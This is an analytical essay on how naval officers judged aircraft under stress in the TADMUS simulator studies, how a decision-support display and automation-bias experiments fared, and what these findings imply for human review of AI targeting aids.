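The captain's precautions made his assessment safer to act on. He told his crew to watch for signs that he was wrong, such as a sudden turn away, which a pilot makes after releasing a missile. He also set a minimum distance at which he would prepare to fire. Before he had any further reason to defend his assessment, he had in effect decided what evidence would make him abandon it.

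### Errors in the simulator

The San Diego laboratory wanted to know where this kind of judgement fails. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes ten pilot sessions, each with three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Aircraft of uncertain origin and intent approached the ship, or one it was protecting, and did not respond to warnings. Initially friendly countries had reasons to change sides, and friendly, neutral and hostile forces all used the same Western equipment, so an aircraft's type did not show which side it belonged to.

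The scenarios ended with the aircraft flying away. The researchers chose this ending because many real encounters are equally inconclusive. Because this left no right answer to score against, they judged how the teams made their decisions. Expert observers noted nearly 150 errors. The most common was losing the tactical picture, with 33 cases. In 21 cases somebody failed to act on what a teammate had said, and in 15 a team was slow to notice or respond to an important contact.

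Within a single scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft already declared hostile. This mistake, which they also made when giving orders about the hostile aircraft, could have had terrible results. Reviewers who approve targets by number from a long list could presumably make the same mistake, even if every label on the list were correct.

The supporting crew members also misled experienced commanders at times, for instance by passing information late. For the main baseline test, the researchers therefore filled the four supporting positions with naval personnel working with them. This made the teams comparable, but it also removed much of the human confusion that had mattered so much aboard Vincennes.

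The study tested 12 active-duty officers, who worked in pairs as commanding officer and tactical action officer. After about an hour and a half of orientation and console training, each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each scenario had between 11 and 14 contacts that needed attention, and many more in the background. The researchers transcribed everything the teams said and searched the transcripts for "tactically significant" errors, which they defined as those that might cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment.

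Hutchins and colleagues report an average of 14 such errors across the teams and scenarios, ranging from 9 to 22. On average, the officers carried out only half the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to issue a warning or to defend the ship against an aircraft that had come within range to fire.

The researchers attributed other errors to a loss of situation awareness, in which the officers no longer had an accurate grasp of what was happening. Of these errors, 55% were wrong actions and 45% were omissions. Mistaken warnings made up 29%. These were often wrong because the aircraft was still in its own country's airspace. Two cases (3%) involved firing on an aircraft. Both counted as errors because the officers skipped steps such as identification or warnings, not necessarily because they fired at the wrong aircraft.

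Morrison and colleagues list the memory failures behind such errors. Officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or an approaching one as moving away. They attached past events to the wrong track, and sometimes believed they had already warned one aircraft when they had warned another. Experienced officers confused climb with descent even in a laboratory, without any gun battle, which makes the altitude error aboard Vincennes look less like a lapse peculiar to one crew.

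The consoles of the time made this mistake easy, because officers had to compare successive altitudes from memory, often after looking at two or three other aircraft. The laboratory designed its prototype display largely so that officers would not have to remember the altitudes.

Morrison and colleagues also observed errors of judgement. Some officers made framing errors that lasted a whole scenario. Others judged a track by unrelated information, such as old intelligence or the outcome of another event. Some became fixated on one task. The researchers do not say how often any of these errors happened.

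Six pairs of officers are too few to estimate how common such errors are in the fleet. Three naval experts agreed closely when they ranked performances by number of errors, with a score of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement makes the ranking credible but does not test the explanations for the errors, because experts can agree that an officer did not issue a warning without knowing whether the cause was memory, distraction or a deliberate choice.

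### How much of this was stress

The simulator tests measured errors under demanding conditions, but not how many of those errors the demands caused. Measuring that would have required comparing similar officers on similar scenarios with fewer contacts, clearer data or more time. Hutchins and colleagues report no such comparison for the baseline test. Poor displays, unfamiliar consoles or a strict reading of the rules could also explain part of the 50% failure rate.

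Morrison and colleagues write that time compression and highly ambiguous information increased decision biases, including task fixation and looking for confirming evidence. The claim is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of people who watched the sessions closely, and they give no figures for the increase.

The pilot sessions came closer to a measurement. Hutchins and Kowalski varied workload and ambiguity, and asked the two senior officers to rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The number of errors differed greatly between scenarios, and one of the five accounted for more than half the cases of a lost tactical picture. However, the teams also seemed to improve as they got used to the equipment, so the totals reflect practice as well as the difficulty of each scenario.

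The explanation involving memory and attention is also an inference. Hutchins and colleagues base it on the pattern of errors and on earlier psychological research, which found that stress reduces working memory and the number of cues people attend to. Their officers did forget things while handling many contacts, as this research would predict. But nobody in the simulator was in danger, so the tests provide some evidence about heavy workload and uncertainty and almost none about fear. That makes them more relevant to a reviewer in a distant headquarters than the programme's name suggests.

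### If the first assessment comes from a machine

The naval findings suggest how an AI decision aid could mislead an expert. If experts settle on an assessment early, by recognition, and tend to keep it, then a label the aid shows them before they examine the data may become that assessment. Their approval would then add little to the aid's judgement. The naval evidence supports some parts of this argument much better than others.

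The best-supported claim is that experts assess situations mainly by recognition. Both the interviews and the simulator transcripts support this, although the researchers used the same theory to code both. They provide less evidence about whether the assessment comes early, because the interviewers counted types of decision but did not time them. The finding is also limited to experienced people. A junior analyst reviewing an unfamiliar kind of target may have few patterns to match and could rely on the label instead.

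Some evidence suggests that a first assessment persists. Framing errors occurred in the simulator, and probably aboard Vincennes. However, the captain who faced the F-4s shows that an expert can resist an alarming first impression. Whether officers usually keep a mistaken assessment or correct it is unknown, because finding the rate would require counting every occasion on which contradictory information arrived and how often the officer revised the assessment.

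The baseline tests did not examine whether a machine's label would affect a person's judgment in the same way as their own first impression. The officers in those tests formed their own assessments or took them from teammates. There is good reason to expect a similar effect, because a label such as "missile launcher" gives people a category they would otherwise have to recognize for themselves, and they form expectations from that category. But people may be more critical of a machine's suggestion than of their own ideas. Only an experiment that varies the label while keeping the data the same can settle this.

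The argument also assumes that a reviewer who has accepted a label will not look for evidence against it. The pilot sessions give slight support to this assumption. An officer can test a pilot's intentions by changing the ship's course and seeing whether the aircraft follows, but only one team did so. A few teams aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, mostly to prepare to shoot rather than to see how the pilot would react. Hutchins and Kowalski did not count these omissions as errors, and these omissions do not show that the teams had already made up their minds.

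Even if every part of the argument is true, the label may not make decisions worse. Suppose a machine labels 95 objects in 100 correctly and an officer's own first impression is right for 80. An officer who adopts the label starts from a mistaken assessment five times instead of 20. The officer may well make fewer errors overall, but is no longer an independent check on the five wrong labels. A commander who counts on human review to catch those five would overestimate the protection it gives.

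As a precaution, reviewers could record their own view of the data before they see the label. This would at least show how often their views differ from the label. It would also sacrifice some of the speed for which the armed forces want the software. The naval researchers did not test this precaution.

### Whether reviewers get the feedback that expertise needs

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied systematic errors in judgement, was much more sceptical of expert intuition than Klein, and the two worked together to find out where they disagreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders broadly meet these conditions, but people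 who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. People can feel just as sure of an intuition when the conditions are missing, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust.

Naval officers only partly meet the conditions. Airliners mostly follow schedules and routes, and an officer who identifies one can often confirm it within minutes. Hostile intent is much harder to learn about, because attacks are rare and an enemy has good reason to break the usual patterns. Most suspicious aircraft fly away, so the officer never learns what the pilot intended. The captain who judged that the F-4s were harassing him got no clear feedback on whether he was right. Long service may therefore make officers very good at recognising ordinary traffic without making them good at recognising an attack.

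Someone who reviews the output of an AI decision aid needs expertise in both the targets and the machine's mistakes. For example, an imagery analyst might need to know what a launcher looks like from the air and that the software tends to confuse launchers with lorries carrying pipes. An experienced analyst may already know the targets, but has to learn the mistakes from experience with that particular software, and an update may change those mistakes after the analyst has learned them.

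Reviewers get practice, since they may see many recommendations, but they are less likely to get useful feedback. After a strike, imagery may show that the weapon hit the building, but not who was inside. If the reviewer rejects a target, there is usually no strike, and nobody may ever find out whether the rejection was right. A reviewer could therefore reject too many sound recommendations for years without finding out, or approve too many bad ones and learn of it only when an investigation or a news report reveals a mistake.

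An armed force could supply some of the missing feedback by training reviewers on past cases in which it has established the truth, mixing such cases into exercises, and following up a sample of rejected targets with further surveillance. The training cases would need to include the software's errors at a realistic rate. It would still be hard to establish whether a particular man is a fighter, and even a reviewer with years of experience may have had little chance to learn from mistakes in such cases.

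## The simulator test of a display built for commanders

After tracing many of the officers' errors to overloaded memory, the San Diego laboratory built a display to reduce how much the commanding officer and the tactical action officer had to remember. Eight expert teams tried it in the simulator. With the display, they picked out important contacts sooner and defended their ships more promptly. The software also labelled each track a threat or a non-threat, but the researchers did not test how officers responded when the label was wrong.

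### Supporting a decision without automating it

The designers' rule against filtering data or taking over decisions rested on a distinction Morrison and colleagues drew between supporting a decision and automating it. The display would present data the ship's systems already held in a useful form at the right moment.

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain the rule by contrasting status displays with command displays. A command display gives an instruction, such as "engage", without reasons. A status display shows what is known about the situation and leaves the conclusion to the user. Earlier experiments had found that people understood the state of a system more accurately with a status display. Someone given a command has to infer what situation would justify it. An officer told to engage an aircraft would first want to list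 the reasons for doing so, which could take as much thought as judging the aircraft unaided. Officers who tried early versions of the display asked for the raw data before any decision to fire, so the designers kept the data available for every contact.

The designers called all six screen modules status displays, though they admitted that several also contained elements of a command. The software ranked tracks by priority, judged which were threats and prompted the officers to act. In practice, the rule allowed the software to interpret data as long as the officers could see the basis for its interpretation and gave the orders themselves. An AI decision aid that shows a reviewer the imagery behind a label could meet this standard. An aid that hides every candidate below a threshold would break the rule's ban on filtering.

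### The track's history and the planned responses

The new display plotted the selected track's altitude against its distance from the ship, with a trail of its past positions, so officers didn't have to remember earlier altitudes. A descent appeared as a falling line. The plot also marked the range of the ship's own missiles and the area from which the aircraft could hit the ship, assuming the worst case for the aircraft's weapons.

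Hutchins and colleagues partly blame the lack of any historical trace for the false reports aboard Vincennes that the aircraft was descending. A trace would have made the climb much easier to see, but only for someone who looked at the trace, and the captain did not usually consult even the readout he had.

Below the plot, a second module listed the responses that the ship's orders specified for the track. It drew each response as a bar on the same distance scale, running from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work. A pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached. Each bar was labelled with a command, such as "jam its radar", and the pointer's position showed the reason for it, in this case that the aircraft had come within the range where jamming would help. The designers wanted to keep officers from missing actions without reducing them to working through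 a checklist.

Hutchins and colleagues describe colours that marked which actions the crew had completed, but Morrison and colleagues write that the version they tested did not show this.

A list of responses also depends on how the target is classified. If the software or the officer misclassifies the aircraft, the module will prompt well-timed actions against one that should have been left alone.

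### The evidence behind the machine's assessment

The evidence display, called Basis for Assessment, was the module most like today's explanations of machine output. The officer selected a hypothesis about the track (threat, non-threat or unknown), and the panel sorted the evidence, unknowns and assumptions to fit that hypothesis.

The designers based the panel on story generation. The software worked with a fixed set of possible conclusions and treated each item of data as pointing to one of them. Where an item contradicted the selected conclusion, the software supplied an assumption that would explain it away. The designers wanted to make framing errors less likely. A 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts gave Hutchins and colleagues some evidence that this might work. When a display made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit, the analysts were less inclined to favour evidence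 for what they already believed.

An invented example shows how such a panel works. Track 7041 has taken off from an airfield that military and civil aircraft share. It is 20 miles from the ship, two miles outside an air corridor, and heading towards the ship. It has climbed steadily from 8,000 to 12,000 feet, an ambiguous height. Its transponder sends a civil code, but the system has also logged a single military reply. The pilot has not answered two warnings, and the ship has detected no fighter radar.

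| | If the officer selects "threat" | If the officer selects "non-threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Heading towards the ship; outside the corridor; one military reply; no answer to warnings | Steady climb; civil code; no fighter radar |
| Evidence against | Steady climb; civil code; no fighter radar | Heading towards the ship; outside the corridor; one military reply; no answer to warnings |
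| Unknown | Type of aircraft; whether it carries weapons; whether the pilot can hear the warnings | The same |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon that can reach the ship; the civil code is a disguise; the pilot is keeping the radar off on purpose | The military reply came from another aircraft; the pilot is not listening to the warning frequency; there is a harmless reason for leaving the corridor |

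The two columns contain the same facts, with the first two rows swapped, but their assumptions differ. The panel is most useful for listing these assumptions, because an officer can check some of them. The identification supervisor can query the transponder again to see whether the military reply comes back. If an officer is assuming that a track carries a weapon, Morrison and colleagues suggest that a friendly aircraft could fly out and look.

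The panel lists each fact under a single conclusion, so it cannot show how strongly the fact supports that conclusion. An officer who only counted entries would find four for a threat and three against. But silence after a warning, for example, is weak evidence of a threat if airliners often fail to answer too. Suppose that 90% of attackers and 60% of airliners ignore warnings. Silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5, which would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. The designers could have added weights, but the machine would have had to do more processing, and nobody has seen enough real attacks to know what the weights should be.

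The panel is also limited by the data it receives. Aegis received only a civil code from Flight 655, so a panel fed by Aegis would have listed no military reply. The officers would still have heard about one over their headsets, and nothing on the panel would have prompted them to ask where it came from. In the laboratory, the display took its data directly from the program that generated the scenario, so it presumably avoided this kind of mismatch.

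### Eight teams and 32 runs

Each team went through four scenarios, two with the existing displays alone and two with the new display added, making 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and displays between teams so that practice would not favour either arrangement. They also trained the officers on both systems and gave them two practice scenarios. All the test scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts, a good number of ambiguous tracks and little time.

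Comparing each team with itself was sensible for such a small group, since some teams are better than others. But the officers using the new display had more equipment, not just different equipment, so the experiment tested the display against no display, rather than against another way of adding the same information.

At set moments in each run, a researcher asked the team which tracks mattered most. Morrison and colleagues compared the answers with a list drawn up by five independent experts. Teams using the display named significantly more of the critical tracks when asked early or midway through the run. There was no real difference late in the run, probably because the dangerous tracks were by then obvious on any screen. The early advantage still matters because an officer who notices an aircraft sooner has time to query it, warn it or send someone to look at it.

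Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. This result best supports the designers' claims, and it addresses the danger exposed by the attack on USS Stark. It is much weaker evidence that the display would help prevent another Vincennes. Suppose a scenario contains ten real threats and ten ambiguous but harmless aircraft, and a team that used to act against six of the threats now acts against eight. If it still acts against only one harmless aircraft, it has become better at telling them apart. If it now acts against three, it may just have become quicker to act against anything. Morrison and colleagues report how often teams acted against real threats, but not how often they acted against harmless aircraft. Similarly, for the probes, they report how many critical contacts the teams named but not how many unimportant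 ones.

Teams warned aircraft, and illuminated them with fire-control radar, about as often with the display as without it. This is some evidence that the display did not make teams more suspicious of everything, since they would then probably have done both more often.

The researchers had predicted that officers with a better picture would delay provocative steps like these. When the scores showed no difference, several of their experts argued that warnings were a poor measure, since a commander who is confident that an aircraft is harmless may rightly leave it alone. They have a point. In an account of later training, Johnston and colleagues note that the rules required officers to check that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, and that in the Persian Gulf an aircraft could often fire on the ship before leaving that airspace. But failure to warn was one of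 the main errors that the list of planned responses was meant to correct, and the experiment provides no evidence that it did.

Morrison and colleagues do not report how many neutral or friendly aircraft the teams fired on. Even if they had, 32 runs would have been too few to show whether the display reduced such mistakes. Teams in the baseline tests made only two improper engagements in 24 runs. At that rate, teams would make one or two in the 16 runs without the new display, and a drop to half that number with the display could not be distinguished from chance. The claim that the evidence panel makes such mistakes less likely therefore rests on its design and on the officers' opinions.

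### Less talk about data

Teams exchanged less sensor data by voice when they had the display. The difference was only just statistically significant. The test has 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 paired observations, but only eight teams took part, so some observations must have come from the same team. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The detailed pattern is more convincing. Requests to clarify an aircraft's speed, altitude or electronic signals were less common with the display, which showed all of these. Requests to clarify where a track was on the map, or how it had responded to a warning, were just as common as before, and the display didn't help with either. If the officers had merely been trying harder because they had new equipment, the reduction would be unlikely to match the display's contents so closely.

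The paper's abstract describes the result as significantly fewer communications to clarify the tactical situation. In the body, however, the significant reduction is in the exchange of data, and the authors report no difference in clarification as a whole.

The researchers also checked whether teams talked more about what a track was likely to do or intend, reasoning that officers who spent less time passing numbers might spend more time thinking aloud about what the numbers meant. They found no difference. The officers may have used the saved time to think privately, but they did not visibly use it to question one another's assessments.

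Less talk could help or harm human oversight. An officer with a plot on his own screen can check it instead of relying on a spoken report that may be false. Hutchins and colleagues describe a commanding officer in the simulator who heard the tactical action officer order a warning, glanced at the track's history and saw the reason for it. He had checked the decision against the data without interrupting anyone. But an officer who reads a radar identification from the screen no longer hears the doubt in the voice of the operator who made it.

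### What the officers used

Once a minute, expert observers noted whether each officer was attending to the new display. On average, the officers were attending to it in 66% of these samples. They mostly used the upper half of the screen, which held the table of current readings, the history plot and the planned responses. Commanding officers used the display somewhat more than tactical action officers, mainly to follow individual tracks, their relative priority and upcoming responses.

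The officers liked the display, rating it 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. They preferred the modules they could take in at a glance and found the text-heavy ones harder, particularly a list of alerts. They still valued the evidence panel, which they said helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly as a way to avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft.

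That combination is a problem for anyone who relies on an evidence display as a safeguard, because officers who consult a panel only when they have time will often not read it when they need it most. The panel might be more useful earlier in an encounter, before the aircraft is close. The display helped officers spot critical tracks early, but nobody measured whether they used the extra time to read the evidence.

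The module most obviously derived from theory was a disappointment. To support feature matching, the designers included a panel of coloured squares showing how well a track's readings fitted the template of a known threat. Officers did not like it much or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version. Officers did like being able to move the cursor over a square to read the underlying data, including the type of radar an aircraft was using and the missile associated with it, without asking anyone.

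The history plot also supported feature matching, and officers rated it highly. The difference may be that the plot left them to recognise the pattern, while the coloured squares gave them the result of the machine's comparison. The squares may also have been badly designed, and one failed module cannot show which explanation is right. An AI classifier's score for a possible missile launcher is more like the squares than the plot, so if the first explanation is right, reviewers might get more from a well-presented sequence of images than from a score.

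Hutchins and colleagues had planned to test the modules separately but lacked the resources. The benefits could therefore have come almost entirely from the plot and the priority list. The researchers recorded how often officers looked at the evidence panel and what they thought of it, but did not measure its effect on decisions.

### Tracking the officers' eyes

A later study used head-mounted cameras to record where officers looked. *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* (Morrison, Marshall and colleagues, 1997) gives preliminary results for seven officers, who each went through an easier and a harder scenario. They looked at the display about 5.5 times a minute in both. Commanding officers looked for longer at a time, and looks tended to lengthen in the harder scenario. Individuals differed widely, and more so in the harder scenario.

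In the paper's charts, officers spent on average no more than about 30% of their time looking at the display, well below what the 66% from the earlier experiment might suggest. The officers and scenarios were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. An observer may also count an officer as attending to a screen while he glances quickly between it and the map. Either way, the officers mostly looked at the display briefly, which suits a plot better than a table of reasons.

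The researchers also showed officers still pictures of the display and asked them questions about a track, with no aircraft approaching and no set deadline. They had analysed the answers of only one tactical action officer, who answered each question five times for different tracks. This officer looked at the evidence panel one time in five when asked what priority a track deserved, and every time when asked "Why might you be wrong".

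The second question also led the officer to look all over the screen, including at modules that the experts had expected to be of little use. Morrison and colleagues took this as a sign that the display might not support critical thinking as well as it could, and proposed gathering the relevant information in fewer places. They may be right, but a careful person looking for a mistake might also search widely. Five trials with one officer can only suggest a hypothesis, though it is a useful one for human review. People may read the evidence against a machine's assessment more reliably if somebody asks them why the assessment could be wrong than if the evidence is only displayed.

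### Disagreeing with the machine

After the experiment, officers often asked to be able to override the software's threat assessments and priorities. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to people reasoning in steps. An officer first reaches an intermediate conclusion, such as that a track is unimportant, and then interprets later data in light of it. If the software still ranks the track as urgent, its later prompts are based on an assessment the officer has rejected.

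An override would fix this, but it would also remove a source of disagreement. An officer could override the only part of the system that still rated a wrongly dismissed track as dangerous, or change the rest of the display to match a mistaken judgment that an airliner was hostile. A compromise would be to show the officer's assessment beside the software's, with the reasons for each. Morrison and colleagues write that the second version incorporated the officers' suggestions. The changes Hutchins and colleagues list include a longer priority list and a better map, but no override.

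The request shows that officers sometimes disagreed with the software or expected to, but not who was right. The researchers do not report how often the software's assessments were wrong, or what the teams did when they were. They could have tested the teams' responses by including deliberately wrong labels, with and without the evidence panel. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the panel helps officers catch a wrong label or makes it more persuasive by giving a tidy list of reasons.

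In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, a later account of the same experiment, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote that significant work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them. The programme's last experiment was meant to do some of that work. Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and training with eight that had neither, so the main comparison could not separate the effect of the display from that of the training. Five more teams had used the display without the training in 1998, mostly to refine the procedure. By June 1999, half of the 16 main teams had taken part. The planned measures covered the speed and accuracy of the team's actions, teamwork, workload and eye movements, but not how often officers accepted or rejected the software's assessment of a track.

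## Laboratory experiments on wrong machine advice

Psychologists who studied cockpit automation gave people an aid that sometimes failed, left correct evidence on the screen, and counted how often people noticed the failures. The San Diego researchers did not run a comparable test of how officers would respond to deliberately wrong labels. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares errors in a simulated flight task with and without an aid that sometimes failed. *Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

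### Omission and commission in a simulated cockpit

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights in a little over an hour. They concentrated mostly on keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events, about one every 40 seconds.

Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters programmed it to miss six events and to give a wrong instruction on six others. They warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always right. A student who noticed that the aid contradicted the gauges or map therefore had no good reason to follow the aid.

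| Type of event | Average with the aid | Average without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct advice from the aid | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 3.92 instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The students with the aid made many more errors of omission than those who had to watch the gauges and map themselves. They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

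In the 1999 study, students without the aid did better on the six unannounced events, but students with it did better over all 100 events. The abstract's statement that people without the aid outperformed those with it is true only of the first result. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the study as a warning about modern cockpit design, which is fair for the aid's failures. Someone deciding whether to install the aid would also need to count the events it helped with.

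Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on events where the aid worked, and about six fewer where it failed. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five, instead of one in eight. This estimate is rough, because people would probably rely less on a worse aid. The scoring was also uneven. On unannounced events, any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing. The overall total also seems to count all six wrong-instruction events as correct for students without the aid.

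Adding up events also treats every error as equally serious. An aid for choosing targets could increase the number of correct decisions but also the number of the worst mistakes, such as strikes on ambulances.

### Why people did not catch the errors

On average, the students overestimated how often the aid made mistakes. They estimated that it caught about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Simply telling reviewers that an AI decision aid makes mistakes may therefore do little good.

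Students who estimated a higher failure rate for the aid tended to make fewer errors, perhaps because suspicion made them more careful. But they gave their estimates afterwards, and anyone who had caught more of the aid's failures would report more of them. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The gauges and map showed when the aid was wrong, but the students may not have looked at them. People need a reason or a reminder to check if they don't look, and a reason to believe what they see if they look but dismiss it.

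Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that gave readers information from both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied.

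Participants mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. Participants also showed no overall preference in two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulated flights had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

The scenarios support this conclusion but can't establish it. A student with a page of text and an exact reliability figure for each source has a much easier task than a pilot with a joystick in one hand. The averages also hid differences between people. In the engine scenario, the most common scores were following the computer about two-thirds of the time and following it about one-third of the time. Discounting clearly can happen too. The Vincennes officer who reported a descent while his readout showed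 a climb may have been looking at the right numbers and discounted them.

In the reactor scenario, the 61 students showed a different bias, towards shutting the reactor down. When the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether a shutdown was needed, the students shut the reactor down in nearly 70% of their choices, whichever source called for it. Someone guided only by the stated reliabilities would have done so about half the time. The bias was stronger when a faulty reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students were more inclined to stop for a possible engine fault in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one.

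Automated aids usually recommend an action, so some apparent deference to machines may be a preference for acting. A reviewer thinking about what a missile launcher could do if left alone might lean towards approving a strike even if a colleague had recommended it.

The students with the aid did not do significantly better at the joystick task than the others, and they found the experiment just as difficult. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that an aid lets people move their attention to other work. People can also show automation bias without being busy. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in a systematic review called *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found reports of it among people doing only one task, mainly when the advice was complicated to check. Checking the intelligence behind a recommended target can be very complicated.

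Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, and so the wrong remedy. They note that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address every cause. For example, an analyst who has learned that the software marks suspicious areas of an image may search the unmarked areas less thoroughly without deciding to trust the software. Telling this analyst to be more sceptical of the marks would not help them find a launcher that the software failed to mark.

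### A second person and a warning

Skitka's report also describes an attempt to reduce the errors. The experimenters assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs on a shorter version of the flight task. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. They taught another group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

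Pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The "Verify" prompt made no difference, and the order to check had no significant effect. Only the explanation of the two errors helped. Students who received it followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omissions, probably because when an event is unannounced, there is no instruction for people to check.

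Adding a second student did not help, which is a little surprising. However, that student also had two-digit multiplication problems to work through, so the result applies more to a busy colleague than to one whose only job is to check. It still casts doubt on safeguards that only add another name to an approval form.

### Wrong information and wrong recommendations

The naval designers preferred displays that described a situation over ones that issued commands. Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, tested this choice on an aircraft identification task. One group received status information about the aircraft, another a recommended identification, and a third both. The groups did about equally well when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance dropped least in the group with only status information.

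Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, found something similar in a task closer to military targeting. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended engagements in varying detail. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

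When the aids worked, people decided faster than they did without them. When the aids were 80% reliable, failures reduced decision accuracy more with the three aids that gave recommendations than with the one that gave information. At 60% reliability, failures reduced accuracy with both types. The advantage of giving information instead of advice may therefore depend on how reliable the aid is.

A wrong recommendation could do more damage than a wrong reading because it replaces more of the person's work. Suppose software misreads an aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet instead of 14,000. If it displays the altitude without a recommendation, the officer still has to compare it with the aircraft's speed, route and radar emissions, and one of these may not fit. But an officer who sees only the label "hostile" has no particular fact to question, because the software has already made the comparison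 and doesn't show the altitude it used.

This argument is weaker if the officer has nothing else to compare the information with. If the only evidence is one photograph and the software gives the wrong location for it, describing the photograph accurately won't protect the building at that location. Missing information can be worse, since the officer may not know to ask for it.

In a follow-up study of the TADMUS display, *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, St. John (1998) tested the module that lists possible responses to a track. Sixteen US Navy officers looked at printed pictures of the display, gave orders, and rated how threatening each aircraft was. They saw the same eight aircraft with three different lists. One list showed every response, another showed only those suited to the aircraft's assumed identity, and the third showed every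 response with the suitable ones marked in colour.

With the short list, officers gave less assertive orders towards aircraft assumed to be commercial, but their threat ratings did not change. The list influenced the half who had served as tactical action officers or commanding officers as much as it influenced the others. The coloured list had much less effect, although it carried the same label and marked the same responses as suitable.

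St. John concluded that the short list affected the officers' orders by leaving options out and did not change what they thought of the aircraft. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine's label simply becomes an expert's own assessment. But the officers remembered the pictures from one list to the next, which would tend to keep their ratings the same, and 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. None of the officers disagreed with the labels, so the experiment does not show what they would have done with a wrong one.

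The result suggests that a wrong label could cause harm even if the officer doubts it. If software mistakes an attacker for an airliner and hides the stronger defensive measures, an officer who is rightly worried may still be slow to use them. Similarly, an AI decision aid that lists the three best units to attack a target, but not the option of sending a drone for another look, could make an officer more likely to attack despite doubts about the target.

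### Rare errors and rare targets

People can get worse at catching an aid's remaining errors as it becomes more reliable. In the targeting experiment, the extra harm from following an aid that made recommendations appeared at the higher reliability level. One likely reason is that people stop checking when checks almost never find anything. If each check takes 20 seconds and always works, a reviewer finds an error every 200 seconds on average when the aid is wrong one time in 10. When it is wrong one time in 1,000, finding an error takes more than five and a half hours of checking on average.

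Checking less can be a sensible response when errors do little harm, but it may not be when an error means firing on an airliner. The reviewer gets equally little reward for each check in both cases.

Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers become less vigilant. If an aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 60, 40 get through. If a better version makes only 20 errors and the reviewers, now less watchful, catch five, only 15 get through, even though the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 25%. A commander who still assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors would expect only eight to get through.

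An aid's reliability also depends on what it is meant to detect and how common that is. Suppose a ship or headquarters deals with 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile. The aid flags 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The aid classifies 950 of the 1,000 contacts correctly, or 95%, but only 19 of its 68 flags are correct, or about 28%. If 200 of the contacts were hostile, the same aid would produce 190 true flags and 40 false ones, and 83% of its flags would be correct. A reviewer who learned to trust the aid in a major battle would trust it far too much on a peacekeeping patrol.

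Human review can, in principle, help a great deal here. If a reviewer approved 90% of the hostile contacts that the aid flags and rejected 80% of the harmless ones, they would approve about 17 hostile contacts and about 10 of the 49 harmless ones. More than a third of the approved targets would still be harmless.

Even this result is probably too optimistic. The software flagged those 49 harmless contacts because they resembled hostile ones, and if the reviewer uses much the same evidence, many of them will look hostile to the reviewer too. Flight 655, for example, would have worried most officers with or without a computer.

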